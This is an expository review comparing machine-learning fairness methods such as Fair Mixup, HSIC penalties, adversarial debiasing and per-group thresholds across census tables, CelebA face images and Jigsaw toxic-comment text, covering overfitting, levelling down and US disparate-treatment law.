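Blending works differently on each kind of data. The Adult table records each category as a 0 or 1, so a blend of a married and an unmarried person can have a value of 0.5 for "married". With photographs, one can blend the pixels or, in a variant called manifold mixup, the network's internal features. The words of two comments can't be meaningfully averaged, so Chuang and Mroueh used BERT to turn each comment into 768 numbers and blended those. They kept BERT fixed and trained only a small network on top of it.

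The Fair Mixup paper compared its method with plain training, gap regularization and adversarial debiasing, varying the fairness weight λ and plotting average precision against the fairness gap. On Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, Fair Mixup had the best trade-off between precision and demographic parity. For equalized odds, it was only slightly better than gap regularization, and the two methods were about equal when the gap was measured on yes-or-no decisions instead of scores.

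On the training rows, gap regularization did better than Fair Mixup, as Chuang and Mroueh had expected. Gap regularization directly minimizes the gap in the training data, but a small gap there may not carry over to new people. Fair Mixup is meant to generalize better because it requires more than equal averages on one sample.

The CelebA experiments trained networks to predict attractiveness, smiling and wavy hair. Men appear in only 23 per cent of the photographs labelled attractive, 35 per cent of those labelled smiling and 18 per cent of those labelled as having wavy hair. Fair Mixup beat the other methods by a wide margin on every task, and blending internal features worked better still.

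The text test used only the 22,835 Jigsaw comments that mention black or Asian people, because these groups differed most in their share of toxic comments. Of the comments mentioning black people, 18.8 per cent were toxic, compared with 6.4 per cent of those mentioning Asian people. Fair Mixup again had the best trade-off for both demographic parity and equalized odds. The equalized odds result is more useful, because even a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of 12.4 points on these comments. Closing that gap would mean missing abuse of black people, flagging harmless comments about Asian people, or both.

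In these results, Fair Mixup helps and ranks first on all three kinds of data, but its inventors ran the test and compared it with only two other fairness methods. Neither was a post-processing method, so we can't tell from this test how Fair Mixup compares with per-group thresholds, which did very well on tables.

### Later tests of Fair Mixup and gap penalties

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) retested Fair Mixup on CelebA, and Delaney and colleagues compared those scores with their own. Fair Mixup narrowed the gap on faces but no longer ranked first. Averaged over the 14 attributes that Ramaswamy and colleagues called gender-independent, the equal opportunity gap was 12.5 points for plain networks, each trained on one attribute. One set of results for Fair Mixup had a gap of 8.0 points with 92.7 per cent accuracy, and another had a gap of 3.6 points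 with 88.5 per cent accuracy. OxonFair's thresholds reached 3.2 points with 92.8 per cent accuracy. The networks weren't identical, since OxonFair's predicted all the attributes at once, but four points of accuracy is a large difference at such similar gaps.

Zietlow and colleagues also trained networks on CelebA with penalties of varying strength on the equal opportunity gap. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell for every group, including the worst-served one. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, in which only the better-served group loses accuracy. The usual accuracy-gap curve doesn't show these losses, so they recommend also reporting the worst-served group's accuracy.

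The least favourable results for Fair Mixup come from tables. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, tested it on income and employment tasks from folktables, with 40 datasets for each task (one for each of the ten most populous US states in each of four years). They considered up to 81 groups at once, some with only a few dozen members, and used a different measure of fairness called multicalibration. A multicalibrated model gives accurate probabilities for every group. For example, if it gives some disabled people a 60 to 70 per cent chance of being employed, about 60 to 70 per cent of them should have a job.

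Halevy and colleagues averaged the percentage change in balanced accuracy and the percentage improvement in calibration for the worst-off group. The results below compare each method with plain training, and higher values are better.

| Task and groups | Fair Mixup (demographic parity) | Plain mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, all groups | −3.4 | +2.9 |
| Income, all groups | −3.3 | +1.2 |
| Employment, disabled people only | +3.8 | −23.2 |
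| Income, disabled people only | −10.1 | +3.2 |

Fair Mixup beat plain training only on the employment task with a single, fairly large group, which is close to the setting it was designed for. Plain mixup usually did better, but it did very badly on that task.

Halevy and colleagues also tested the parts of Fair Mixup separately. Training on blended examples seemed to help. Filling each batch with equal numbers from a group and from everyone else seemed to hurt, possibly because the model then trained on less data from the majority. The effect of the fairness penalty was unclear.

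These results measure something different from the original ones on Adult, so they don't overturn them. If two groups have different base rates, a well-calibrated model must give them different average scores. The demographic parity version of Fair Mixup pushes those averages together, so it must lose some calibration. Still, even within census tables, changing the groups and the fairness measure was enough to take the method from best to worse than plain training.

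### HSIC and its rivals

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, which took 14,428 hours of GPU time. They used small neural networks for tables, ResNets for faces shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels, and fixed BERT features for comments. Besides plain training, they tested gap regularization, HSIC, the prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing and LAFTR.

HSIC had the best trade-off overall, although it did worse on images than on tables. Han and colleagues don't say which method did best on text.

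The result for tables needs some caution because it comes from a plot that combines nine datasets and scales each gap relative to the gap under plain training. Some of these datasets had almost no gap to correct. On the folktables task of predicting a change of address, plain training left a demographic parity gap between men and women of only 0.18 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17 over ten runs. Halving that gap counts as much on the plot as halving Adult's gap of 17 points. Han and colleagues marked this task and several others as unsuitable for testing fairness, but the combined plot includes them.

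HSIC had a larger gap to close on faces. Plain training left a gap between men and women of 52 points for attractiveness, 34 for wavy hair and 14 for smiling. Closing a larger gap means changing many more predictions, which would reduce accuracy more even with an ideal method. The weaker results on faces may therefore have less to do with images than with the tasks that researchers choose for them.

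Adversarial debiasing was unstable. Its results were scattered across the plot, and changing λ did not move the gap in a predictable direction. The combined plots for images and text leave out both adversarial methods, so this finding applies mainly to tables. On CelebA face images, Delaney and colleagues found that an adversarial method had a wider equal opportunity gap than plain training (19.6 points against 16.5). In Chuang and Mroueh's tests, adversarial debiasing did worse than Fair Mixup on all three kinds of data. The poor ranking of adversarial debiasing seems to transfer between kinds of data better than any other method's good ranking.

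The text test was smaller than the others and included only gap regularization, the prejudice remover, HSIC and plain training. Han and colleagues found that the trade-offs on comments were similar to those on tables and images in most cases.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how stable training was on text data. According to the body of the paper, accuracy fluctuated during training while the fairness measures were relatively stable for most methods, the opposite of what happened on tables and images. But the caption of the figure showing these results reports that the fairness measures fluctuated more. That caption may have been copied from the one for the tabular results, which has almost the same wording, and never updated. Until someone repeats the test, neither account is good evidence that text differs from other data.

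On all three kinds of data, a larger λ usually gave a smaller gap, except with adversarial debiasing. This pattern doesn't give a value to start from, and the penalties run on different scales. Han and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 4 for gap regularization and from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC.

They stop training when the step size reaches a set value. According to the settings they list, the step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks tenfold every 50 steps, so the rule amounts to training every model for 150 steps, whatever the dataset. Their evidence for the rule is that the fairness measures had settled by then, and they don't compare it with other stopping rules.

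### Newer penalties on tables and faces

Researchers have continued to develop penalties of this kind, often testing them on tables and faces but not on text. Liu and colleagues penalize the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence. Like HSIC, it uses a kernel, but it compares the shapes of two score distributions while correcting for differences in scale. They report smaller gaps with competitive accuracy on four tables and on CelebA, and say the trade-off depends less on the exact setting than with older penalties.

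Monnier, George and colleagues extended the mutual information penalty to several sensitive attributes at once in *MIFair*. They formed eight groups from sex, race and relationship status on Adult, and four from gender and the label "chubby" on CelebA. A stronger penalty narrowed the gaps between groups on both datasets. For hair colour on CelebA, the strongest setting removed 96 per cent of the measured dependence and reduced accuracy by at most 9.1 per cent. They tested only demographic parity on CelebA and ran no rival method there, so the results support the claim that the penalty helps, but not that it works better than other methods.

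In Monnier and colleagues' results on Adult, the penalty had to be about 80 times as strong for equal opportunity as for demographic parity to bring the differences between all pairs of groups below 20 points. A penalty strength (λ) that does not carry over between fairness measures on the same table is unlikely to carry over to photographs.

### Thresholds on faces and comments

To use per-group thresholds on photographs and comments, where nobody supplies the group, OxonFair relies on a network that has two final layers, or heads. One gives the usual score *f(x)*, and the other estimates the group, *g(x)*. The model makes a positive prediction when

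$$f(x) - t\cdot g(x) \ge 0$$

where *t* holds one cut-off for each group. If *g* were always right, this would be exactly the per-group threshold used on tables. Both heads are weighted sums of the same internal features, so after choosing *t* the toolkit can merge them into a single new final layer. The finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one and needs no group label as input.

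Delaney and colleagues choose the cut-offs on examples that the model hasn't trained on, because a model can show no gap on its training rows and still have one on new people. In an experiment on Adult, they trained a decision tree on default settings. It fitted its training rows perfectly, so it had no equal opportunity gap on them. They compared OxonFair with a method from the toolkit Fairlearn, which enforces fairness on the training rows and so had nothing to correct. On new people, the gap was 8.8 points with Fairlearn and 1.1 points with OxonFair, and accuracy was 81 per cent with both. With models that overfit less, the two toolkits gave broadly similar results on tables.

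On CelebA, thresholds had the smallest gap for all three types of attribute. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the equal opportunity gap.

| CelebA attributes | Plain training | Adversarial | Domain-independent | OxonFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-independent | 93.1 / 16.5 | 92.7 / 19.6 | 92.6 / 7.8 | 92.8 / 3.2 |
| Gender-dependent | 86.7 / 26.4 | 86.1 / 25.0 | 85.6 / 6.5 | 85.8 / 3.9 |
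| Inconsistently labelled | 83.0 / 21.9 | 82.5 / 29.1 | 82.3 / 17.2 | 82.1 / 2.4 |

It is less clear whether thresholds avoid the harm that Zietlow and colleagues found with gap penalties. When Delaney and colleagues grouped the photographs by both gender and label, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 64.1 to 72.3 per cent for gender-independent attributes. In another comparison over 32 attributes, the worst group's accuracy fell from 61.7 to 54.2 per cent. When OxonFair was set to maximize this accuracy directly, it reached 78.5 per cent on the same 32 attributes.

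In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, OxonFair did not narrow the equalized odds gap for wavy hair. The toolkit's users choose both the fairness measure and the kind of accuracy to preserve, so a result for OxonFair applies only to the configuration tested.

For text, Delaney and colleagues used Polish tweets grouped by the author's gender and Jigsaw comments grouped by the religion or race they mention. The religion groups were Christian, Muslim and other. They ran OxonFair with several settings, and the table shows two, one that preserves ordinary accuracy and one that preserves balanced accuracy. In both, OxonFair estimates the group from the text. The first three columns of figures give the equal opportunity gap in points. The last two give the share of toxic comments each model caught, calculated from the published accuracy, balanced accuracy and number of toxic comments.

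| Method | Gap: Twitter, gender | Gap: Jigsaw, religion | Gap: Jigsaw, race | Caught: religion | Caught: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 21.4 | 7.3 | 23.7 | 75% | 62% |
| Word swapping | 16.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 75% | 51% |
| Dropout | 13.8 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 70% | 60% |
| Rebalancing | 19.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 78% | 53% |
| Demographic parity penalty | 17.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 48% | 48% |
| Equal opportunity penalty | 13.2 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 51% | 47% |
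| OxonFair, accuracy | 8.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 23% | 26% |
| OxonFair, balanced accuracy | 7.3 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 72% | 69% |

Every method narrowed the gap on Twitter. On Jigsaw's news comments, word swapping, dropout and rebalancing all widened the gap for religion but narrowed it for race, so these methods can work on news comments as well as tweets.

The two penalties narrowed the gap in every column, but on Jigsaw they also made the model much worse at catching toxic comments. For religion, the demographic parity penalty cut the share of toxic comments caught from 75 to 48 per cent. Ordinary accuracy still rose from 75.0 to 85.5 per cent, because most comments are harmless and the model flagged fewer of them by mistake. A model that catches few toxic comments about any group will tend to have a small equal opportunity gap. OxonFair has the same problem when set to preserve accuracy. It had the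 smallest gap for religion but caught fewer than a quarter of the toxic comments.

OxonFair did much better when set to preserve balanced accuracy. It narrowed the gap for religion to 4.8 points and still caught 72 per cent of toxic comments. For race, it nearly closed the gap and caught more toxic comments than plain training did. Delaney and colleagues also applied thresholds to tweets in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. The gap narrowed in all four languages, although accuracy in Portuguese fell from 60.7 to 52.1 per cent.

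The exact figures are uncertain. The test set for race has only 25 toxic comments that mention Asian people, so one comment changes that group's true positive rate by four percentage points. In the Twitter data, one gender has fewer than 30 hateful tweets. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that OxonFair did worse on text than on faces, and attribute this mainly to the shortage of toxic examples.

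### Which conclusions transferred

The table compares the methods. "Helps" means that a method narrows the gap on all three kinds of data without losing too much accuracy. "Ranks first" means that it beats its rivals on all three, and "tuning" means that the same way of setting it up works on all three.

| Method | Tables | Faces | Comments | Helps | Ranks first | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
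| Gap regularization | Narrows the gap | Narrows it, but every group lost accuracy in one test | Narrows it, but misses more abuse | Partly | No | Partly |
| HSIC | Best trade-off | Weaker | Usual trade-off, no clear winner | Partly | No | Partly |
| Adversarial debiasing | Unstable | Wider gap than plain training in one test | Behind Fair Mixup | No | No | No |
| Fair Mixup | Best on Adult, poor with many groups | Best at first, later behind thresholds | Best in its first test | Partly | No | Unclear |
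| Per-group thresholds | Narrow the gap | Smallest gap in the toolkit's own test | Narrow it, at a cost that depends on the setting | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Word swapping, dropout, rebalancing | – | – | Mixed, even within Jigsaw | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The case for transfer in all three senses is strongest for thresholds, mostly because people tune them by choosing cut-offs on examples the model hasn't seen, which worked on census rows, photographs and comments. With gap regularization and HSIC, a larger λ gives a smaller gap on all three kinds of data, but each dataset needs its own value of λ.

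All three studies changed other things along with the kind of data. Chuang and Mroueh tested fairness by gender on Adult and CelebA but by race on Jigsaw. They also trained whole networks on tables and faces but only a small network on top of BERT for comments. For text, Han and colleagues did the same, while Delaney and colleagues trained all of BERT. Delaney and colleagues also went from two groups of people on CelebA to three groups of topics on Jigsaw religion.

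Even tests on the same dataset, Jigsaw, differ. Delaney and colleagues adopted Chuang and Mroueh's setup for race, but in their data about 30 per cent of comments about black people and 10 per cent of those about Asian people are toxic, compared with 18.8 and 6.4 per cent in the original. Han and colleagues' plain model was only 68 per cent accurate. On Chuang and Mroueh's comments, a model that never flagged anything would be more than 80 per cent accurate, so Han and colleagues probably used a sample with a much larger share of toxic comments. Their paper can't confirm this, because its entry for Jigsaw repeats the description of CelebA. With plain training, the equal opportunity gap for race was 3.1 points in Han and colleagues' test and 23.7 in Delaney and colleagues'. That difference is larger than the effect of most of the fairness methods in either study.

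## Why can one method behave differently on a table, a face and a comment?

Researchers usually apply the same fairness method to different kinds of model depending on the data. For tables they often use small models such as logistic regression. For faces and comments they mostly use neural networks with millions of parameters, which can memorize their training data. Many fairness methods measure a model's errors on that same data, so if the model has memorized it, the method can have nothing to correct. Tables, faces and comments also differ in how easily a model can tell which group an example belongs to, which affects any method that treats groups differently.

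### When a model makes no training errors

Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly, so that Ŷ = Y throughout. Everyone with a positive label then gets a positive prediction, and nobody else does, whichever group they are in:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,S=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,S=B)=1$$

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,S=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,S=B)=0$$

Both components of the equalized odds gap are zero on the training data, so a penalty of λ times the gap is also zero, however large λ is. The network may still make more errors on new people in one group than in another, but the training loss does not measure this.

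In practice, fairness penalties use scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A network can classify everyone correctly while giving positives in one group an average score of 0.95 and positives in the other 0.80, so some penalty remains. But as training continues, the ordinary loss pushes those scores towards 1, and the penalty fades.

A demographic parity penalty still has an effect when every prediction matches its label. The demographic parity gap then equals the difference in base rates, which was 20 points in the invented example, and the network can reduce it only by getting some training examples wrong. The same network, trained on the same dataset, can therefore be affected by a demographic parity penalty but not by an equalized odds penalty.

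Zietlow and colleagues put the argument in terms of three sources of error. Noise (*N*) is disagreement between labels for the same input, bias (*B*) is the systematic error of a model that is too simple, and variance (*V*) is the error that comes from having trained on one particular sample. The difference between two groups' expected error rates is then

$$\text{gap} = |(N_A-N_B)+(B_A-B_B)+(V_A-V_B)|$$

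With a small model, noise and bias dominate, and both show up in the training data, so balancing the groups' training errors roughly balances their errors on new people. A large network has almost no bias. Zietlow and colleagues also treat the noise as zero, because image datasets usually give each photograph a single label, which the network can memorize. That leaves the difference in variance between the groups, |*V*_A − *V*_B|, which researchers can estimate only on examples held out of training.

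Setting the noise to zero is a simplification, because CelebA contains thousands of pairs of near-identical photographs, many with conflicting labels. But memorizing inconsistent labels doesn't help a network predict new ones, so its training errors still predict its test errors poorly.

### Changing only the size of the network

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that capacity matters, because it changed only the size of the model and kept the photographs, labels and groups the same. It tested the fairness method MinDiff, a penalty in the TensorFlow software that compares the groups' scores among people whose true label is positive.

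One experiment trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs, varying the width of the first block of layers from 1 to 64 channels. Networks about 11 or more channels wide could fit the training data perfectly. A second experiment varied the width in the same way on Waterbirds, with the background as the sensitive attribute. On both datasets, MinDiff worked on models too small to fit the training data perfectly and had little or no effect on larger ones. In the large CelebA networks, the equal opportunity gap on the training photographs fell to zero, which switched off MinDiff's penalty.

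Veldanda and colleagues could switch it back on by stopping the ordinary loss from reaching zero. One way is to end training early, and another is weight decay, which discourages large parameters. They also tried flooding, which replaces the ordinary loss *L* with

$$L' = |L-b|+b$$

for a small number *b*, such as 0.05. Whenever the loss falls below *b*, the next training step pushes it up again, so some error always remains for the penalty to work on. With suitable regularization, the large networks became fairer than the small ones. Early stopping gave the fairest models on Waterbirds, and flooding did so on CelebA.

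This may help explain why gap regularization narrowed the equalized odds gap on six of seven image datasets in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues. They tuned weight decay and other training settings separately for each method, which may have left more training error for the penalty to reduce.

### X-rays and unfamiliar faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, had already found that fairness penalties often fail on deep networks. In one task, detecting five conditions in chest X-rays, they compared the model's AUC for men and women. The table gives the average gap in points.

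| Training method | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal loss penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that training with penalties can produce a less fair network than plain training, but they base this on a test set of only 234 images. On the validation set, which has about 45,000 images, the penalties changed the gap by less than half a point. These results are more consistent with the penalties having almost no effect than with their doing harm. The study also doesn't test the exception for demographic parity, because it measured AUC and not how often the network gave each sex a positive prediction.

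The equal loss penalty narrowed the gap between men and women on the test images, but the differences between age groups grew for one of the conditions. Researchers call it fairness gerrymandering when a model becomes fairer for the groups being measured and less fair for others.

Their other task was face recognition, in which a network matches a new photograph to a reference photograph of the same person. With ordinary training, the network was less accurate for women, so they trained one to separate women's faces more widely from one another. On new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. But on people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women dropped from 90.7 to 85.7 per cent.

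Cherepanova and colleagues also tried calculating the penalty on held-out images, which should help if training errors are the problem. This failed too, on both tasks. They suggest that the network overfitted the held-out images as well. For the X-rays, they also mention a simpler explanation. The penalties were poor proxies for the AUC gap, since the gap did not shrink even on the images used to calculate them.

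Per-group thresholds also use held-out data, but they leave the network unchanged and set only one number for each group, so they are much less able to fit noise in the sample than a penalty that can change millions of parameters. They can also target the gap directly instead of a smooth approximation of it. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) falls between these approaches because it adjusts only the network's final layer.

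### Overfitting on tables

Models trained on tables can also overfit if they are flexible enough. The decision tree that Delaney and colleagues trained on Adult had no gap on its training rows but a gap of 8.8 points on new people. Choosing thresholds on held-out data cut that gap to 1.1 points. A random forest with default settings was also perfect on its training rows, and Fairlearn left it with a test gap of 7.5 points. Thresholds chosen on held-out data reduced this to 3.3 points at the same accuracy.

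The difference was larger on a table of heart attack patients, from which the researchers had removed half of the men without complications to create a disparity between the sexes. The test gap was 11.8 points with Fairlearn and 2.9 with held-out thresholds, which lowered accuracy from 89 to 87 per cent.

How much a model overfits depends on the amount of data as well as the model. *FRAPPE* (2023) trained models on all of Adult's training rows but gave the MinDiff penalty group labels for only 0.1 per cent of them, fewer than 50 people. The gap in false positive rates soon vanished for those people but kept growing on the test set. With plenty of group labels, the gap was small on both the labelled training rows and the test set. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on COMPAS, the table of criminal records. Several in-processing methods were fairer on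 training data than on test data, and the difference was largest when there were few training examples.

A method's behavior therefore depends on the model's capacity relative to its data, especially the data with group labels. Faces and comments seem special mainly because researchers nearly always use large networks on them. Even among studies on Jigsaw, Delaney and colleagues trained all of BERT while others trained only a small network on top of it, so the same penalty could behave differently from one study to the next. This is an inference from the experiments on images and tables, since Veldanda and colleagues did not vary network size on text.

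### Levelling down

The gap penalty that Zietlow and colleagues tested on CelebA cut the equal opportunity gap on new photographs from 12.5 to 3.8 points, even though the zero-error argument implies that a penalty has nothing to reduce once the network fits its training data perfectly. A penalty can still affect the network early in training, before it has memorized the data, and a strong one can keep it from fitting the data well at all. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act much like random noise in the training steps. Noise can close a gap because a classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on both groups.

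Their detailed results, averaged over gender-independent attributes, show which groups did worse when the gap shrank. The baseline for each method is the plain network above it, because some methods trained one network per attribute and others trained a single network for all of them. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Method on CelebA | Accuracy: worse group | Accuracy: better group | True positive rate: worse group | True positive rate: better group | Equal opportunity gap |
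|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain, one network per attribute** | 90.1 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 73.9 | 12.5 |
| Gap penalty | 87.9 | 94.4 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 3.8 |
| Generated pairs | 89.9 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 9.1 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 90.4 | 94.4 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 14.3 |
| **Plain, one network for all** | 89.5 | 93.7 | 57.1 | 72.3 | 15.2 |
| Weighting | 89.1 | 93.4 | 59.7 | 67.4 | 7.7 |
| Domain-independent | 88.9 | 93.0 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 9.6 |

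With the gap penalty, the network's true positive rate fell by almost 18 points for the better-served group and by 9 for the worse-served group, so the gap between them narrowed. Accuracy fell by more than two points for the worse-served group and hardly at all for the other, so the accuracy gap widened.

Zietlow and colleagues conclude that existing methods make the classifier worse for every group. That holds for accuracy in this table, but two methods raised the worse-served group's true positive rate, the measure that equal opportunity uses. Weighting raised it by nearly 3 points. Domain-independent training raised it by 9 and also raised the better-served group's rate. Zietlow and colleagues distrust this measure because a classifier can improve its true positive rate just by predicting positive more often. Accuracy fell slightly with both methods, so some of the gain probably came that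 way. Whether this counts as levelling down depends on whether missed positives matter more than false alarms.

Their own remedy, g-SMOTE, follows from the variance argument. It uses a generative network to blend similar faces that share a label, and adds the results to the training data. The adaptive version uses held-out photographs to find the worst-served group, then generates more faces like those in that group. With groups defined by gender alone, it raised the worst-served group's accuracy by only 0.2 points and widened the equal opportunity gap. It did better with four groups defined by gender and label together. Over 32 attributes, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent and the gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

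Levelling down also occurred in face recognition. Cherepanova and colleagues used an adversarial method to remove signs of gender from men's photographs. The accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1 to 87.7 per cent for men and from 89.5 to 85.9 per cent for women. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), a review, reports levelling down in language tasks as well.

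Levelling down doesn't require overfitting, though. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found it with logistic regression on four folktables tasks, using equalized odds thresholds set on held-out rows. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy, which weights positives and negatives equally, fell by 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within a point of plain training's in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

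The constraint itself causes this loss. Equalized odds requires the same pair of error rates for every group, so the group whose outcomes the model predicts least well limits the rates for all of them. More generally, a fairness measure that requires only equality can be satisfied by improving results for one group or by worsening them for another, which is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is often the most accurate way to satisfy such a measure, so a method that maximizes accuracy will tend to level down. Held-out data can fix the overfitting, but avoiding levelling down also requires a different goal, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group.

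### How a network can apply thresholds without a group column

Unlike a census table, a photograph has no column for race or sex, but a network can often infer them. The two-headed design behind OxonFair comes from *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022).

Both heads start from the same list of internal features, *z*(*x*), and each computes a weighted sum:

$$f(x)=w_f\cdot z(x)+b_f,\qquad g(x)=w_g\cdot z(x)+b_g$$

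The label head *f* predicts, say, whether the person is smiling, and its ordinary cut-off is zero. The group head *g* learns to output 1 for men and 0 for women. After training, they combine the two heads using two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2$$

The prediction is positive when *F*(*x*) is above zero, which is the same as

$$f(x) > -a_2-a_1\,g(x)$$

The right-hand side is a cut-off that depends on the group. If *a*₁ is −1 and *a*₂ is 0.5, a woman needs a score above −0.5 and a man needs one above 0.5. If the group head is unsure and outputs 0.5, the cut-off is 0, halfway between. Substituting the two weighted sums into *F* gives

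$$F(x)=w\cdot z(x)+b,\qquad \text{with}\quad w=w_f+a_1w_g,\quad b=b_f+a_1b_g+a_2$$

This is again a single weighted sum of the same features, so one ordinary final layer can replace both heads, and the finished network has no separate output for gender. To choose *a*₁ and *a*₂, Lohaus and colleagues tried many pairs on held-out photographs and kept the most accurate one that met the fairness target. They did this only for demographic parity, and Delaney and colleagues later extended the method to other fairness measures.

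How well this works depends on how often the group head is right. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of the positives in group A and 70 per cent in group B, a laxer cut-off would raise either figure by 10 points, and the group head's mistakes are unrelated to the scores. Applying the laxer cut-off to everyone in B and no one in A would close the gap. If the group head is right 98 per cent of the time, a few people get the wrong cut-off and a gap of 0.4 points remains. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, B reaches only 77 per cent while A rises to 83, leaving a gap of 6 points. At 50 per cent accuracy, the gap is still 10 points. A larger shift in the cut-off can make up for an inaccurate group head, but it also produces more false positives.

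The group head predicted perceived gender on CelebA correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Lohaus and colleagues compared their method on eight attributes with thresholds based on the true group labels. Both methods cut the demographic parity gap by the required 80 per cent for all eight, and their accuracies differed by less than a point. A penalty on the gap met the same target for only one attribute. So a demographic parity penalty can be hard to control even though memorization doesn't disable it.

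The advantage of tables also depends on having the group column. Delaney and colleagues inferred race from the other columns of COMPAS and aimed for an equal opportunity gap below 2.5 points. On the test rows, the gap fell only from 15.1 to 10.5 points, and accuracy dropped from 66.1 to 61.2 per cent. Wrong guesses about race may partly explain this, but so may overfitting, because Delaney and colleagues set the cut-offs on training rows in this experiment.

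### Is this disparate treatment?

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bans using "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to remedy past inequality. Lohaus and colleagues say that their two-headed network does apply different cutoff scores to different groups, and that inferring the trait from a photograph is no defence.

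They argue that penalties can have the same problem in a less visible form. They trained networks with a demographic parity penalty for 72 pairs of CelebA attributes and tested how well a simple classifier could recover the sensitive attribute from each network's internal features. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the classifier tended to do this better when the penalty was stronger. The penalized networks seemed to separate the groups in order to treat them differently.

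For predicted attractiveness, the two-headed method reproduced a penalized network's decisions about as well as retraining that network with a new random seed. Lohaus and colleagues then used this copy to test whether each decision would change if the person's apparent gender were different. Under the strictest penalty, up to 30 per cent of decisions changed, compared with about 7 per cent from a new seed alone. For smiling, where the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the network was treating the genders differently.

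Some legal scholars think it is legally safer to build fairness into a system's design than to adjust scores afterwards. Others argue that any use of racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues think this depends on the system and its data. One possible defence is that the original labels were biased, so two people with the same score were never in the same position.

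Their analysis covers education, employment and housing, and they note that EU law allows more latitude. The analysis applies most directly to tabular methods, since employers and landlords often base decisions on records. On Jigsaw, the threshold depends on which identities a comment mentions, so two people who write about the same group face the same threshold.

### Does knowing the true group help on text?

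Delaney and colleagues thought OxonFair might do worse on text than on faces because a short text reveals less about a person's gender or religion than a photograph does about gender. This explanation is plausible for Twitter authors' genders, but less convincing for the religions and races mentioned in Jigsaw comments, which are often clear from the wording.

They tested the idea by running OxonFair again with the true groups. The table gives the equal opportunity gap in points for three settings, each preserving a different measure of performance. F1 combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flagged comments that are toxic.

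| Data and measure preserved | Plain training | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish tweets, gender: accuracy | 21.4 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Polish tweets, gender: F1 | 21.4 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Polish tweets, gender: balanced accuracy | 21.4 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| Jigsaw, religion: accuracy | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Jigsaw, religion: F1 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Jigsaw, religion: balanced accuracy | 7.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
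| Jigsaw, race: accuracy | 23.7 | 2.1 | 12.3 |
| Jigsaw, race: F1 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 16.4 |
| Jigsaw, race: balanced accuracy | 23.7 | 0.4 | 20.5 |

Using true groups gave a smaller gap in four of the nine comparisons and a larger one in five. The published race results don't label which figures used true groups, so the last three rows are correct only if those results follow the same order as the other two tables. Delaney and colleagues saw no reliable improvement and concluded that the main limit was a shortage of toxic and hateful examples.

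The counts support the claim that examples were scarce. OxonFair set the cut-offs for the Polish tweets using 172 hateful tweets from one gender and 13 from the other. It aimed for a gap below 5 points on these tweets, but a single tweet from the smaller group moves that group's true positive rate by 7.7 points. For race, the test set had only 25 toxic comments about Asian people, so a difference of about five comments could produce the jump from 0.4 to 20.5 points. In both cases, the margin of error on a single gap can reach about 20 points either way.

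Religion had the most examples, with at least 148 toxic comments per group for setting the cut-offs and 78 for testing. It was also the only case where using the true groups gave a smaller gap in all three settings. This is weak evidence that knowing the group helps a little when there is enough data, though the largest improvement was 3 points.

Because of the same shortage, the test can't rule out a benefit from true groups. OxonFair's success on faces doesn't settle the question either, because gender is easy to infer in CelebA and the dataset has far more examples. Few men in CelebA wear earrings, but its validation photographs should still include about 110 men labelled as wearing them.

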